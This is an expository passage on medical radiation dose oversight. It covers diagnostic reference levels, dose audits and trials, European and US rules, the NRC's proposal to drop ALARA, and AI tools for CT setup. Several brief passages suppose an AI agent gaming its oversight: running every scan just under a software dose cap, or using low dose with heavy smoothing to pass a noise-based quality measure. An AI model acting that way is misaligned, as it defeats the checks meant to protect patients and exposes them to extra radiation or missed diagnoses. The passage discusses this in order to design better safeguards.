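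The deviation index also depends on a well-chosen target. AbuAzzah, Alrehily and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232*, analysed 38,916 examinations from a Saudi hospital with equipment from three manufacturers. They sorted the examinations into 45 groups by manufacturer, body region and view, and the average deviation was more than one point in 40 of them. Neither the service contracts nor the hospital's own quality checks included a routine review of the targets.

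The overall average was −3.1, so detectors typically received about half the target exposure. If the images were good enough, the targets were too high, and a technologist who raised the index to zero would have doubled the dose for no benefit. The hospital's data had no image-quality scores, so the study could not determine whether the exposures or the targets were wrong.

AbuAzzah and colleagues calculated that if the hospital moved each target to match the average exposure in its group, the share of examinations within one point of target would rise from 11.3% to 34.3%, with no change to any patient's dose. They recommend checking image quality, patient dose and equipment first, because a new target based on poor practice would make that practice look normal.

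Repeatedly resetting the target could also hide exposure creep. Suppose exposures rise by 10% a year and a department moves its target to the current average every January. The average deviation never exceeds about 0.4 points, but after seven years the dose has nearly doubled.

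## Diagnostic reference levels: auditing typical doses after the fact

A department that compares its exposures only with its own recent average can let them rise gradually for years. Diagnostic reference levels (DRLs) let it compare its doses with those of other hospitals. The ICRP introduced the term in 1996. The British and Australian schemes draw on its current guidance, Publication 135, by Vaño and colleagues.

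If a software limit blocks doses above 20 mGy, an agent can still choose 19 mGy for every abdominal CT. An audit could catch this by showing that the hospital's typical dose was 19 mGy, while most hospitals managed with about 10 mGy.

### How the procedure works

The ICRP procedure runs in a cycle:

1. A national body chooses an examination and a dose quantity. It gives priority to examinations that are common or deliver high doses. For CT it uses the CTDIvol of each scan series and the DLP of the whole examination.
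2. Each hospital in the survey collects doses from at least 20 patients, and preferably 30 for CT. If it collects fewer than 50, it should keep to a standard size, such as adults of 60 to 80 kg who average about 70 kg.
3. The hospital takes the median of those doses.
4. The national body ranks the hospitals' medians and sets the DRL at the 75th percentile. In a large country, 20 to 30 hospitals are enough for a first survey.
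5. Hospitals across the country compare their own medians with the DRL.
6. A hospital with a higher median investigates without undue delay. The likeliest causes are a mistake in the survey, the equipment, the scan protocol or the operator's skill.
7. If the dose is higher than the examination needs, the hospital corrects the cause and surveys again.

Hospitals should repeat the comparison every year for CT, and national bodies should revise their levels every three to five years. Children need separate levels by weight for scans of the trunk, because an obese teenager can weigh more than 100 times as much as a premature baby. Vaño and colleagues rule out using effective dose to set the levels, because it depends on factors unrelated to how a hospital used its scanner.

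Dose audits use the median rather than the mean because a few extreme doses can shift the mean. If 29 patients receive 10 mGy and one receives 100 mGy, the mean is 13 mGy but the median is still 10 mGy. The median better reflects the hospital's usual practice, but it doesn't show that one patient received ten times the usual dose.

### A worked example

Suppose eight hospitals survey their abdominal CT scans. A real survey would need more hospitals, but eight keep the arithmetic short.

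| Hospital | Median CTDIvol, first survey | Above the DRL of 12 mGy? | Median CTDIvol, second survey | Above the DRL of 10.5 mGy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 mGy | No | 6 mGy | No |
| B | 7 mGy | No | 7 mGy | No |
| C | 8 mGy | No | 8 mGy | No |
| D | 9 mGy | No | 9 mGy | No |
| E | 10 mGy | No | 10 mGy | No |
| F | 11 mGy | No | 11 mGy | Yes |
| G | 13 mGy | Yes | 13 mGy | Yes |
| H | 18 mGy | Yes | 10 mGy | No |

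In the first survey, the 75th percentile lies between the sixth and seventh medians, 11 and 13 mGy, so the DRL is 12 mGy. Hospitals G and H have to investigate. Hospital H finds that someone halved the slice thickness without adjusting the noise target, which nearly doubled the dose. The hospital then brings its median down to 10 mGy. Hospital G mostly scans patients to assess small liver tumours. Its radiologists compare images at several doses, decide that they need 13 mGy, and leave the protocol unchanged.

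When the hospitals repeat the survey, the sixth and seventh medians are 10 and 11 mGy, and the DRL falls to 10.5. Hospital F now exceeds it without having changed anything. The DRL falls as the highest doses come down, which gives hospitals that passed the first survey a reason to look at their protocols.

A hospital whose typical dose is close to the DRL can fall above or below it by chance. If doses vary between patients with a standard deviation of 30%, the median of 30 patients has a standard error of about 1.25 × 30%/√30, or 7%. A hospital with a true median of 11.5 mGy would then have about a one in four chance of measuring a median above a DRL of 12 mGy.

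### Why a DRL is not a limit

A hospital that exceeds a DRL has to find out why, but it may keep the dose if it has a good reason. Vaño and colleagues call the DRL an arbitrary threshold that does not separate good practice from bad. It is based on the doses hospitals already use, so about a quarter of them exceed it when it is published. If the DRL were a limit, hospital G would have to use images that its radiologists consider inadequate.

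Hospitals also cannot use a DRL to judge one patient's dose, because it describes people of standard size. Suppose a hospital correctly gives its average patient 10 mGy. Someone 8 cm thicker needs about 40 mGy for an equally clear image, so comparing that scan with the DRL of 12 mGy would wrongly mark it as excessive. Someone 8 cm thinner needs about 2.5 mGy but could receive four times that dose without exceeding the DRL. Warnings about single scans therefore use separate, much higher alert values. The IAEA does let hospitals start from the DRL when they adapt a protocol to a patient, provided that the DRL does not determine the dose.

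### The achievable dose

A DRL gives hospitals already below it no further target. To give them one, the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) publishes a second figure, the *achievable dose*. This is the median of the survey, so half of the hospitals already work at or below it. Vaño and colleagues also recommend the national median as a further guide.

In the first survey above, the achievable dose is 9.5 mGy and the mean across the hospitals is 10.25 mGy. The mean would fall by 9% if only hospitals G and H came down to the DRL of 12 mGy, and by 17% if every hospital above the achievable dose came down to it. The 17% figure overstates the possible reduction, because hospital G has a good reason for its higher dose.

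Vaño and colleagues advise hospitals whose typical dose is below the national median to check that their images are good enough before trying to reduce the dose further.

### National trends

Doses have fallen in countries that audit them. Britain's health protection agency used DRLs and achievable doses for more than 20 years, and the NCRP reports that the 75th-percentile dose fell by 55% over that period. American reference levels for CT fell by 21.8% overall in about a decade, according to *CT Radiation Dosing* (Hall, 2026), an interview with two medical physicists who measured the change. The level fell by 31.2% for chest CT with contrast and by 15% for neck CT with contrast.

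A DRL is a 75th percentile, so these figures describe hospitals near the top of the range, and average doses may have fallen by more or less. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the decline came from audits, because scanners improved over the same years, and UW Medicine credits training and individual settings as well as dose monitoring. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare audited hospitals with similar unaudited ones.

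Most recent evidence comes from *dose registries*, databases that automatically collect dose figures from many hospitals. A registry can include every scan instead of a sample of 30, which removes most of the chance error. But if hospitals choose whether to join, the registry may not represent those that don't. The NCRP raised a related concern about data from accreditation programmes, because a site that wants accreditation may lower its doses for the assessment.

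### Why doses differ between hospitals

An audit is useful only if hospitals can change the doses they give. If high doses came mainly from large patients or old scanners, a hospital above the DRL could do little to lower its doses.

Rebecca Smith-Bindman led an international comparison of 2.0 million adult CT examinations, performed between 2015 and 2017 at 151 institutions in seven countries. Even after her team adjusted for each patient's age, sex and size, the average effective dose for an abdominal CT varied almost fourfold, from 7.0 mSv in the Netherlands to 25.7 mSv in Japan. Differences between types of hospital or makes of scanner were much smaller, typically 10 to 30%.

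They then adjusted for how staff used the scanners, including tube voltage, mAs, scan length and number of scans per examination. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that this removed nearly all the variation between countries. The researchers concluded that the differences were due more to local choices than to patients or machines, and that hospitals could therefore bring doses to a common standard.

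The last adjustment is weaker evidence than it seems, because voltage, mAs and scan length largely determine the dose. A model that includes them will explain most of the variation whatever the reason for the settings. The stronger evidence is that patient size and scanner model explained so little of the variation before that adjustment. The reason for the scan might still account for part of the difference, because the researchers knew it for only some examinations. The national figures are also rough, because 133 of the 151 institutions were American, three were Japanese and one was Dutch.

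### Testing whether feedback lowers the dose

In an early attempt to act on such differences, University of California hospitals shared their dose figures and best practices, then met to agree on common standards. AuntMinnie's *Sharing best practices cuts CT dose substantially* (2017) reports dose reductions of 19 to 25%. The project was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

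Smith-Bindman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 100 facilities in six countries and 864,080 adult patients. The trial's registration entry, Veeva's *CT Dose Collaboratory*, describes a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every facility eventually receives the intervention, but at a randomly assigned time. Facilities still waiting serve as the comparison, so the analysis can account for improvements that would have happened anyway.

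Each facility first received only audit feedback, a report comparing its doses with those of other facilities. Later it received feedback along with specific suggestions and training in quality improvement. *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Single-Component and Multicomponent Interventions* (2020), which describes the trial, concludes that the combined programme significantly reduced doses, particularly organ doses, while feedback alone had modest effects.

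UCSF's *Simple Techniques Could Lead to Thousands of Fewer Cancers from CT Scans* (2020) reports that the largest reduction in high-dose scans was 58%, in the body regions where doses tend to be highest. This reduction is relative, so if 25% of a facility's scans had been high-dose, 10.5% would still be. The average dose may fall much less, because most patients were not in the high-dose group.

Physicians were no less satisfied with the images afterwards. That is reassuring, but satisfaction doesn't guarantee diagnostic accuracy, because a radiologist may not know about a tumour that a grainy image hid. The combined programme also always came second, so some of its effect may have been a delayed response to the earlier feedback.

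The trial is the best available evidence on dose audits, and it suggests that reporting a high dose is not enough to correct it. A technologist who learns that the hospital's median is 18 mGy still has to find out that a noise target is the cause. Vaño and colleagues likewise write that comparison with a DRL is not sufficient by itself and that somebody has to identify and correct the deficiency.

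### Legal duties in Europe and Australia

Several governments require hospitals to audit doses but leave the DRL advisory, as the ICRP recommends. The EU's 2013 directive on radiation protection requires member states to establish, review and use DRLs, and to ensure that hospitals investigate when their doses consistently exceed these levels. The UK's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 place similar duties on the employer, usually the hospital or clinic.

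The UK Health Security Agency's *National Diagnostic Reference Levels (NDRLs)* explains how the British values are set. The agency or a professional body runs a survey, normally publishes it in a peer-reviewed journal, and submits the proposed levels to a working party, where at least two members review them. The working party reviews each level again within five years and can keep, update or withdraw it. Recent surveys have covered about 30% of installed machines, compared with 80% for the first CT survey in 1989. If the hospitals that take part are the more careful ones, the published DRL will be lower than the true 75th percentile.

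*Diagnostic reference levels*, from Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, quotes a code of practice that requires hospitals to compare their typical doses with DRLs at least once a year. The code also requires a review when typical doses exceed the DRL or when exposures fail to provide useful diagnostic information.

### The US Medicare measure

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has a measure called "Excessive Radiation Dose or Inadequate Image Quality for Diagnostic Computed Tomography in Adults", which works differently from a DRL. Radiology Business' *Medicare proposal eliminates plan to make CT radiation-related quality measure mandatory* explains that the measure gives the proportion of a hospital's scans that exceed a threshold for dose or for image noise, in 18 categories of examination.

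The measure is the percentage of individual scans that fail. If 80 of a hospital's 1,000 scans exceed the dose threshold and another 40 are too noisy, its score is 12%, even if its median dose is ideal. A hospital cannot improve its score by cutting doses so far that the images become too noisy, because those scans also count as failures. The thresholds don't depend on how other hospitals perform, so every hospital can do well.

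Voluntary reporting for outpatient departments began in January 2025, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) planned to make it compulsory from 2027. Hospitals objected because they were concerned about the complex software interfaces needed for reporting, according to AAPM's *CMS Proposes Voluntary Reporting of the Excessive Radiation Quality Measure*. CMS has clarified that hospitals may use any vendor's software that meets the requirements.

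The final rule for 2026 dropped the deadline. In a passage that the medical physicist Mary Ellen Jafari circulated to colleagues, CMS wrote that it expected to propose a new date in its rule for 2027. The proposed rule came out in July 2026 without a new date. Health Policy Alternatives' *Medicare Program* (2026) lists the CT measure as voluntary for every payment year from 2028 to 2032, with no penalty for hospitals that don't report it. CMS issued the final 2027 rule on 3 November (Muoio, *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, 2026), and is very unlikely to have made the measure compulsory in it, since it had not proposed to.

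Two other Medicare programmes include the measure, one for hospital inpatients and one for individual clinicians. As of January, Springer (2026, *ExRad eCQM update*) understood that reporting was optional in both.

Compulsory reporting would probably make the data much more complete. While reporting is voluntary, hospitals with poor results have little reason to submit them. An outpatient department that fails to report a compulsory measure loses two percentage points from its annual payment increase, and CMS expects only 64 of 3,362 hospitals to miss the full increase in 2027. The penalty applies to missing data and not to high doses, so the measure would still work as an audit.

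### Hospitals just below the level

A hospital that passes the comparison may conclude that its dose is right. Hospital F passed the first survey at 11 mGy, and the procedure did not require it to check whether 9 mGy would be enough. The IAEA warns that a dose below the DRL does not necessarily mean that performance is satisfactory, and advises hospitals to keep looking for ways to reduce the dose without compromising the examination.

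The achievable dose is meant to solve this problem, and regular revision of the DRL also helps, but both depend on a hospital's willingness to act. In many countries a hospital that exceeds the DRL must investigate, but one that exceeds only the achievable dose usually has no such duty. Revision can also be slow. If surveys were five years apart, hospital F could have kept its protocol for that long before its typical dose exceeded the lower DRL.

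A group of hospitals can set its own local DRLs, normally lower than the national value. Vaño and colleagues suggest these for departments that have already worked on their doses, and base them on more frequent surveys. Local DRLs suit hospitals that already want to improve, while the others keep the national value.

### A standard drawn from current practice

The DRL is set so that about three quarters of the surveyed hospitals pass, whatever doses they use. If all eight hospitals in the example doubled their doses, the DRL would rise from 12 to 24 mGy, and the audit would still flag only G and H. Digital detectors created this risk because many departments raised their exposures at about the same time. The higher doses would have looked normal against a DRL from a survey taken after that change.

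Comparing new surveys with old ones reveals a general rise in doses if someone surveyed the hospitals before the rise began. Comparing countries can reveal a dose that is high throughout one of them. In Smith-Bindman's study, the share of abdominal scans above a common benchmark ranged from 4% to 69% by country, so a hospital with an ordinary dose for its own country could be well above the benchmark elsewhere. For regions such as the EU, Vaño and colleagues recommend a regional DRL equal to the median of the national ones. A country whose national DRL is higher than that has reason to examine its practice as a whole.

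Such comparisons need care because, as the IAEA points out, another country may use different scanners, scan for different reasons or measure the dose in a different phantom. A body scan's CTDIvol is roughly twice as high when it is based on the 16 cm cylindrical phantom instead of the 32 cm one, so two hospitals can display very different figures for the same exposure. All these comparisons also depend on hospitals choosing their settings separately, which they would no longer do if many of them used the same learned policy.

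Conversely, because the DRL is set at a percentile, a quarter of hospitals exceed it even if every hospital has chosen its dose well, and the investigations at those hospitals will find nothing to correct. Mahadevappa Mahesh, one of the two physicists whom Hall interviewed, says he wants the repeated surveys to show what hospitals are doing and how they can tighten it up, not simply to push doses lower.

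### Low doses and poor images

A hospital can pass a dose audit with images too grainy to use. A missed tumour may harm a patient far more than a few extra millisieverts, and repeating a scan doubles the exposure. The NCRP notes that a patient whose image is inadequate has been exposed needlessly, however low the dose.

The ICRP and IAEA therefore treat an unusually low median as another reason for review, and Vaño and colleagues accept that dose optimisation may sometimes raise the dose. However, data on dose are much easier to collect than data on image quality. A scanner reports its CTDIvol automatically, whereas radiologists have to judge whether the images answer the clinical question. Australian hospitals can audit a sample of their CT images with a protocol from the radiologists' college, but this takes specialists' time.

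Medicare's measure uses image noise as a substitute, because software can calculate it for every scan. Noise is an imperfect guide because reconstruction software can smooth an image enough to pass the noise check but blur a small lesion in the process. A policy trained to do well on the measure could exploit this by choosing a low dose and heavy smoothing.

### Patients the median leaves out

A median does not change when doses rise among patients who already receive more than it. Suppose a hospital gives 60% of its abdominal patients 9 mGy, but uses an old protocol at night that gives the other 40% 20 mGy. The median is 9 mGy, so the hospital passes a DRL of 12 mGy. Each night patient receives roughly 7 mSv more than a day patient. If the hospital scans 10,000 people, the 4,000 night patients receive about 28,000 mSv extra in total, for which the linear model predicts about three extra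 cancers.

The standard way to find such a group is to divide the data. Australian hospitals calculate a separate median for each scanner where the dose depends on the equipment, as it does in CT. The IAEA recommends separate levels for each clinical purpose and patient group. Purpose-specific DRLs are already common in Europe, and Kalpana Kanal, the American study's lead author, told Hall that the United States needs to move toward them too, because a subtle diagnosis requires a higher dose than an obvious one.

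Dividing scans into more groups leaves fewer patients in each. A hospital with 600 abdominal scans a year has plenty for one median. If it divides them by two scanners, five clinical purposes and three patient sizes, its 30 groups will average 20 patients, the smallest sample that Vaño and colleagues recommend. Some groups will have far fewer, and ARPANSA warns that an unusual median in a small sample may simply reflect which patients were in it.

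Dividing scans into groups also works only if someone chooses the right groups. An analyst who separates scans by clinical purpose but not by time of day would miss the old night protocol. Counting the scans above a threshold, as Medicare's measure does, would show that 40% of the doses were high without anyone having to guess which patients received them. The count would not explain why, but staff could then examine what those scans had in common.

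### Patients scanned before the audit

An audit can prevent further harm, but the patients in its sample have already been exposed. Cedars-Sinai overdosed 206 patients in 18 months, or about 11 a month. If the hospital had audited its perfusion scans every year, the faulty protocol could have stayed in use for up to 12 months and reached nearly 140 people. Even an audit that began on the first day would have needed almost three months to collect doses from 30 patients.

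Detecting an eightfold error does not require such a large sample, because the first few scans would have shown it. The delay in that case came from the schedule for comparing doses. ARPANSA advises hospitals to compare their doses once a year and whenever they introduce new equipment or exposure parameters. If Cedars-Sinai had compared the first five patients under its new protocol with the last five under the old one, it could have stopped using the new protocol within weeks.

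Smaller errors take longer to find. A 10% rise in dose is only about one and a half standard errors in a sample of 30, so a hospital would need several hundred patients to be reasonably sure of it. A registry that receives every scan reaches that number soonest. Vaño and colleagues recommend reviewing such data regularly for adverse trends.

National figures used to take years to appear. American officials surveyed CT doses at 267 sites in 2005 and 2006, but were still analysing the results when the NCRP wrote its report at least four years later, so the council had to base its CT levels on a random subsample of 40 sites. A later study of 2014 data took about three years to appear, whereas Kanal, Mahesh and their colleagues published the 2025 data in about six months. Mahesh told Hall that a DRL "is not a one-time done deal", and hopes to publish updates within a year or six months of collecting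 the data.

Frequent software updates make audits harder to time. Vaño and colleagues call for a new survey after any substantial change in technology or software. If a developer substantially updated an agent every month, a hospital would have only a month to collect a new sample of at least 20 patients for each examination, and it might never collect enough for a rare one.

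## The US proposal to keep dose limits and drop the duty to go lower

A hospital whose typical dose exceeds a diagnostic reference level has not broken a limit, but in many countries it has to investigate. US nuclear law imposes a broader duty of this kind on anyone licensed to use radioactive materials. Licensees must keep doses to workers and the public below legal limits, and must then reduce them further until they are as low as is reasonably achievable (ALARA). In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to keep the limits and abolish the duty to reduce doses further.

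The NRC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, lists 31 December as the planned publication date. The rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and the NRC could still change it. For now, ALARA remains a legal requirement for NRC licensees.

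### The old rules and the order to reconsider them

The annual limits of 50 mSv for a worker and 1 mSv for a member of the public would, by themselves, allow a power plant to give every worker 49 mSv a year. ALARA forbids this when a reasonable measure, such as shielding a pipe or rehearsing a repair, would lower the dose. In 2021 the NRC denied three petitions that asked, among other things, for an end to ALARA. It explained that licensees had to take reasonable measures but did not have to reach the lowest possible dose.

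In a May 2025 executive order meant to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model behind it. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order claimed that they "lack sound scientific basis". Trump also asked the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, which in their purest form would make any dose below the limit acceptable without further precaution.

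In its proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the linear model and rejected a system of limits alone, because nobody has established a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. But it concluded that licensees and inspectors had lost sight of the word "reasonably" in ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), and that another clarification would not fix this.

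The Energy Department, which sets radiation rules for its own laboratories and nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA when *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported on the NRC's plan in July. The department has a tighter dose limit for workers, which Pappas gives as 20 mSv a year.

### How the graded approach would work

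Current rules require licensees to use procedures and engineering controls to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable. The proposal would instead require them to use these measures, plus a "graded approach to dose management", to keep doses within the limits. Under the graded approach, doses that reach preset levels below each limit would trigger predefined actions.

| Who is exposed | Expected dose in a year | What the licensee would do |
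|---|---|---|
| Worker | Above 1 mSv | Train the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker | Above 5 mSv | Monitor the worker's dose individually |
| Worker | Above 50 mSv | Use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
| Member of the public | Below 0.25 mSv | No analysis of further reductions |
| Member of the public | 0.25 to 1 mSv | Compare the cost of reducing the dose with the benefit |
| Member of the public | Above 1 mSv | Obtain the NRC's approval first |

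The existing training and monitoring requirements help people notice a dose but do not oblige anyone to reduce it. The steps for public doses below 1 mSv would appear in guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

The guidance would also let a licensee justify skipping a protective measure if it cost more than $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each 10 mSv it avoided, added up over everyone exposed. For example, shielding that spared 40 workers 2 mSv each would avoid 80 mSv in total, which is worth $41,600 at that rate. The licensee could decline the shielding on these grounds if it cost $60,000, but not if it cost $30,000.

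A price is clearer than the word "reasonable", and it applies to doses far below the limit. But the NRC had not published this part of the guidance when it proposed the rule, and the rule itself contains no price. The NRC says that companies generally spend well above its benchmark to avoid dose. If they cut their spending to the benchmark, they would drop some protective measures and doses would rise.

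### New exceptions to the limits

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's press release, *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards* (2026), stresses that the dose limits would stay the same. The proposal does keep the numerical limits, but it makes them easier to exceed.

An employer could authorise a worker to receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year total stayed within 250 mSv. Someone who had received 5 mSv in each of the previous four years would have 230 mSv left, so the employer could authorise the full 100 mSv. The employer would have to approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker the risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. An existing procedure also allows a doubled dose, but it has a lifetime cap and requires more paperwork. No licensee has reported using it since it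 began in 1991.

The proposal would still forbid doses to the public above 1 mSv a year, as Pappas reports, but only for licensees without special permission. Licensees can already ask the NRC for a limit of up to 5 mSv. The proposal would remove that maximum and leave the NRC to judge each request.

The NRC would also raise its constraint on radioactive air emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year for the most exposed person. It estimates that 70 years at the current level adds about 4 fatal cancers per 10,000 people, and 70 years at the proposed level adds about 9. About 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of cancer anyway.

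The NRC would also delete a limit of 0.02 mSv in any hour for areas open to the public, because it considers the limit on the annual total sufficient. For cancer risk, this is consistent with the linear model. Fluoroscopes have the opposite arrangement, with a legal limit on dose rate but none on total dose.

### What would change in hospitals

The proposal covers workers, members of the public and licensed radioactive materials. In a hospital, it applies to the staff who handle radioactive drugs and implants, and to people who come near patients treated with them. It does not limit the dose a patient receives from treatment.

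It also does not govern the dose a patient receives from X-ray machines or CT scanners, which produce radiation electrically. The FDA sets performance standards for that equipment, and states regulate its use. Diagnostic reference levels, CT dose alerts and the duty to optimise imaging doses would therefore not change.

The main medical changes concern visitors and families. An unpaid adult caregiver could receive up to 20 mSv while looking after a patient who has to stay in hospital, and up to 50 mSv after the patient goes home. Each limit would apply to a whole course of treatment. The NRC already grants exemptions for caregivers in hospital and argues that their presence can be essential to the patient.

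The proposal would be stricter in one respect for other people around a discharged patient. Their 5 mSv limit currently applies separately to each hospital release, so four rounds of treatment could expose them to a total of 20 mSv. The proposal would apply the 5 mSv limit to all four rounds combined.

States that license radioactive materials under an agreement with the NRC would have to remove ALARA from their own versions of the rule. Any state that also applies its ALARA clause to staff who work with X-ray machines would have to decide whether to keep it for them.

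### The commission's case

The NRC's most convincing complaint is that ALARA sets no point at which a licensee can stop reducing doses. Companies differ widely in what they spend to avoid the same dose, and an inspector can always ask why they did not do more. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that "the 'reasonable' part got lost" and people drove doses as low as possible.

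Reducing dose can also create other risks. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott the example of a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a little airborne radioactivity. The equipment slows the worker down, and the heat stress may do more harm than the radiation would have.

The individual limits can also cause waste. Suppose a repair involves a total dose of 80 mSv. One worker would exceed the annual limit, so the company assigns two, who receive 40 mSv each. The linear model predicts the same number of cancers either way, but using two workers may cost more and take longer. The proposed extension would let one worker do the repair, though that worker would then bear the whole risk.

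The NRC's claim that the limits are already protective is weaker. The agency told McDermott that they are set well below the levels associated with health effects. That fairly describes tissue injury, but the proposal itself cites a 2020 analysis which found that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

A 45-year career at the limit would add up to 2,250 mSv. The risk figure the NRC uses for air emissions puts the chance of dying from a radiation-induced cancer at that dose at roughly 11%. The US workplace safety regulator treats one death per 1,000 workers as a significant risk. David Richardson, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that a career at the limit would raise a worker's lifetime risk of getting cancer by 20%. These calculations show how much harm the limit permits rather than forecast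 actual harm, because hardly anyone receives such doses.

The economic case also looks modest. The NRC expects the whole proposal to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, while a single plant can cost more than $30 billion. It did not quantify every benefit, and clearer rules may matter more to companies designing new reactors.

### Whether doses would drift towards the limits

Critics worry that doses could rise without the duty to reduce them. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public doses under ALARA are well below 0.25 mSv and might not stay there "without that regulatory pressure". Plants now aim to keep doses from radioactive wastewater to no more than 0.03 mSv a year. The proposal would require action only at 0.25 mSv, about eight times as much.

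Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the NRC to improve ALARA, since it already allows trade-offs between cost and dose. Higley's objection concerned the worker limit. The ICRP recommends an average of 20 mSv a year, which the NRC declined to adopt partly because American workers already received less. ALARA had helped make the higher US limit tolerable, so Higley said the country might need to adopt the ICRP's limit if ALARA is dropped.

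The industry rejects the prediction. Doug True, chief nuclear officer of its trade association, told McDermott that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits". The NRC also expects doses to stay far below the limits. Plants would still have to restrict access to areas of high radiation and carry out more surveys there, which makes work in them slow and expensive.

The NRC writes that workers' doses rarely approach even a small fraction of the limits. When the Environmental Protection Agency assessed the current rules, it examined air emissions from 412 facilities. At most of them, the member of the public with the highest exposure received no more than 0.01 mSv a year, and no facility exceeded the constraint of 0.1 mSv. A dose limit alone would not explain doses that far below it, although some facilities may have had little to release.

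The NRC attributes the low worker doses to the industry's dose management, which it says is generally based on ALARA. That supports the critics, since the proposal would remove the requirement behind those practices. But the cost of working in high-radiation areas and the companies' own internal limits also discouraged high doses. Nobody has separated the effects of the three, because American plants have operated under all of them at once.

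Doses could therefore plausibly rise after the change, but this is a prediction. The rise would probably be small at existing plants, which have established programmes. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that these plants would not have to change them. The effect at new reactors is more uncertain, because their designers could choose less shielding from the start. Even there, doses might settle well below the limit if high-radiation work stayed expensive.

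Comparing doses at the Energy Department's sites before and after the department dropped ALARA could provide early evidence of the effect. A slow rise in doses might be hard to see at NRC-licensed sites, because the proposal would set a threshold for reporting workers' doses and let licensees with emissions below 0.25 mSv keep their records on site instead of sending the NRC an annual report.

### A ceiling for an AI agent

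The same question arises for any controller that works under a ceiling, including an AI agent that chooses CT settings. A nuclear plant gains from higher doses only by spending less to avoid them, while an agent rewarded for clear images gains directly from the radiation. The agent therefore has a stronger reason to use whatever dose the ceiling allows. It also lacks the plant's practical reasons to stay below the ceiling, unless its developers supply them.

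They could do so by penalizing dose in the agent's score, much as the NRC puts a price on dose. An agent scored only on image quality has reason to choose 19 mGy when the limit is 20 mGy. If each extra milligray also lowered its score, it would choose 19 mGy over 10 only when the clearer image was worth the extra 9. Putting the penalty only in a guidance document would not be enough.

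## Learned policies and language model agents that choose CT settings

CT scanners on sale in 2026 calculate many of their own settings, which a technologist checks before the scan. Researchers are testing systems that would choose settings more freely. In two studies that involved no patient scans, a team at Duke University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained a policy whose score falls as the dose rises, and a group at Siemens and a German university had a language model edit the files that control a scanner.

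### What scanners on sale automate

Before a scan, the patient must lie at the centre of the ring that holds the tube and detector. Software can now do much of this positioning. The FDA (2020) cleared GE's Auto Positioning, which captures the patient's position in three dimensions, as an aid for technologists setting up an examination. On GE's Revolution Ascend scanner, the technologist reads a barcode on the patient's chart or tag and the software suggests protocols, according to AuntMinnie's *GE launches new Revolution Ascend CT scanner*. A deep-learning algorithm then calculates the table's height and how far it should move.

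Patient centring affects dose because the exposure controller estimates the patient's size from the overview image, or *localizer*. If the table is at the wrong height, the patient lies too close to the tube or too far from it. A patient who is too close looks larger on the localizer, so the controller sets too much current, and being too far away has the opposite effect.

The measured benefits of AI tools vary. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a test on 220 COVID-19 patients in which automatic positioning raised centring accuracy from 92% to 99% and cut the dose by 16%. Ward's *CT radiographers can play key role in AI implementation* reports a larger reduction from Italy, where 50 cancer patients received a 29% lower CTDIvol on average on a new machine with AI tools than in earlier scans on an old GE machine. But positioning and scan length were about as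 accurate on the old machine, so most of the reduction probably came from the newer scanner and its image reconstruction.

Technologists usually set the scan range by hand on the localizer, and they often add a margin to avoid missing anything. According to *TOPOS*, a paper on automating this step, 30 to 60% of scans cover too much of the body. The extra length can add a lot to the dose. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* includes a study of 35 patients who had head scans on two generations of scanner. Scans on the newer one had a 44% lower CTDIvol but a 17% higher DLP because they were longer.

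Automatic tube current control is standard on modern scanners from every major manufacturer, as *Influence of Off-Centre Positioning, Scan Direction, and Localiser Projection Angle* notes. Many scanners also set the voltage automatically. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes the commercial tools as mostly based on rules or simple models. Systems that learn from data to recommend a whole protocol have begun to appear on consoles, but many are still investigational.

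### What regulators and technologists check

The United States regulates CT scanners as Class II devices, a middle risk category. A manufacturer can sell a new version if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared new software for two Siemens scanners on this basis. The changes included retrained algorithms for the positioning camera and automatic scan ranges for more parts of the body.

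Siemens compared the retrained camera software with the previous version and found its accuracy comparable or better. In a separate test, more than 90% of the automatic scan ranges needed no editing. On a scanner with 40 patients a day, that could still leave up to four ranges that a technologist has to notice and correct.

Siemens' submission to the FDA restricts the scanners to trained and qualified users, and it lists CT Dose Check among the standards the company considered. In a workflow proposed by the American College of Radiology (ACR), software would set the scan range and load the voltage, current and rotation time for the patient's size, but the technologist would still review and adjust them.

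A substantially equivalent scanner is about as safe and effective as its predecessor, but either can give more radiation than a scan needs. Equivalence would also be harder to show for an agent that set the exposure without a person confirming it, because the cleared scanners rely on a trained operator.

### A policy trained on simulated patients

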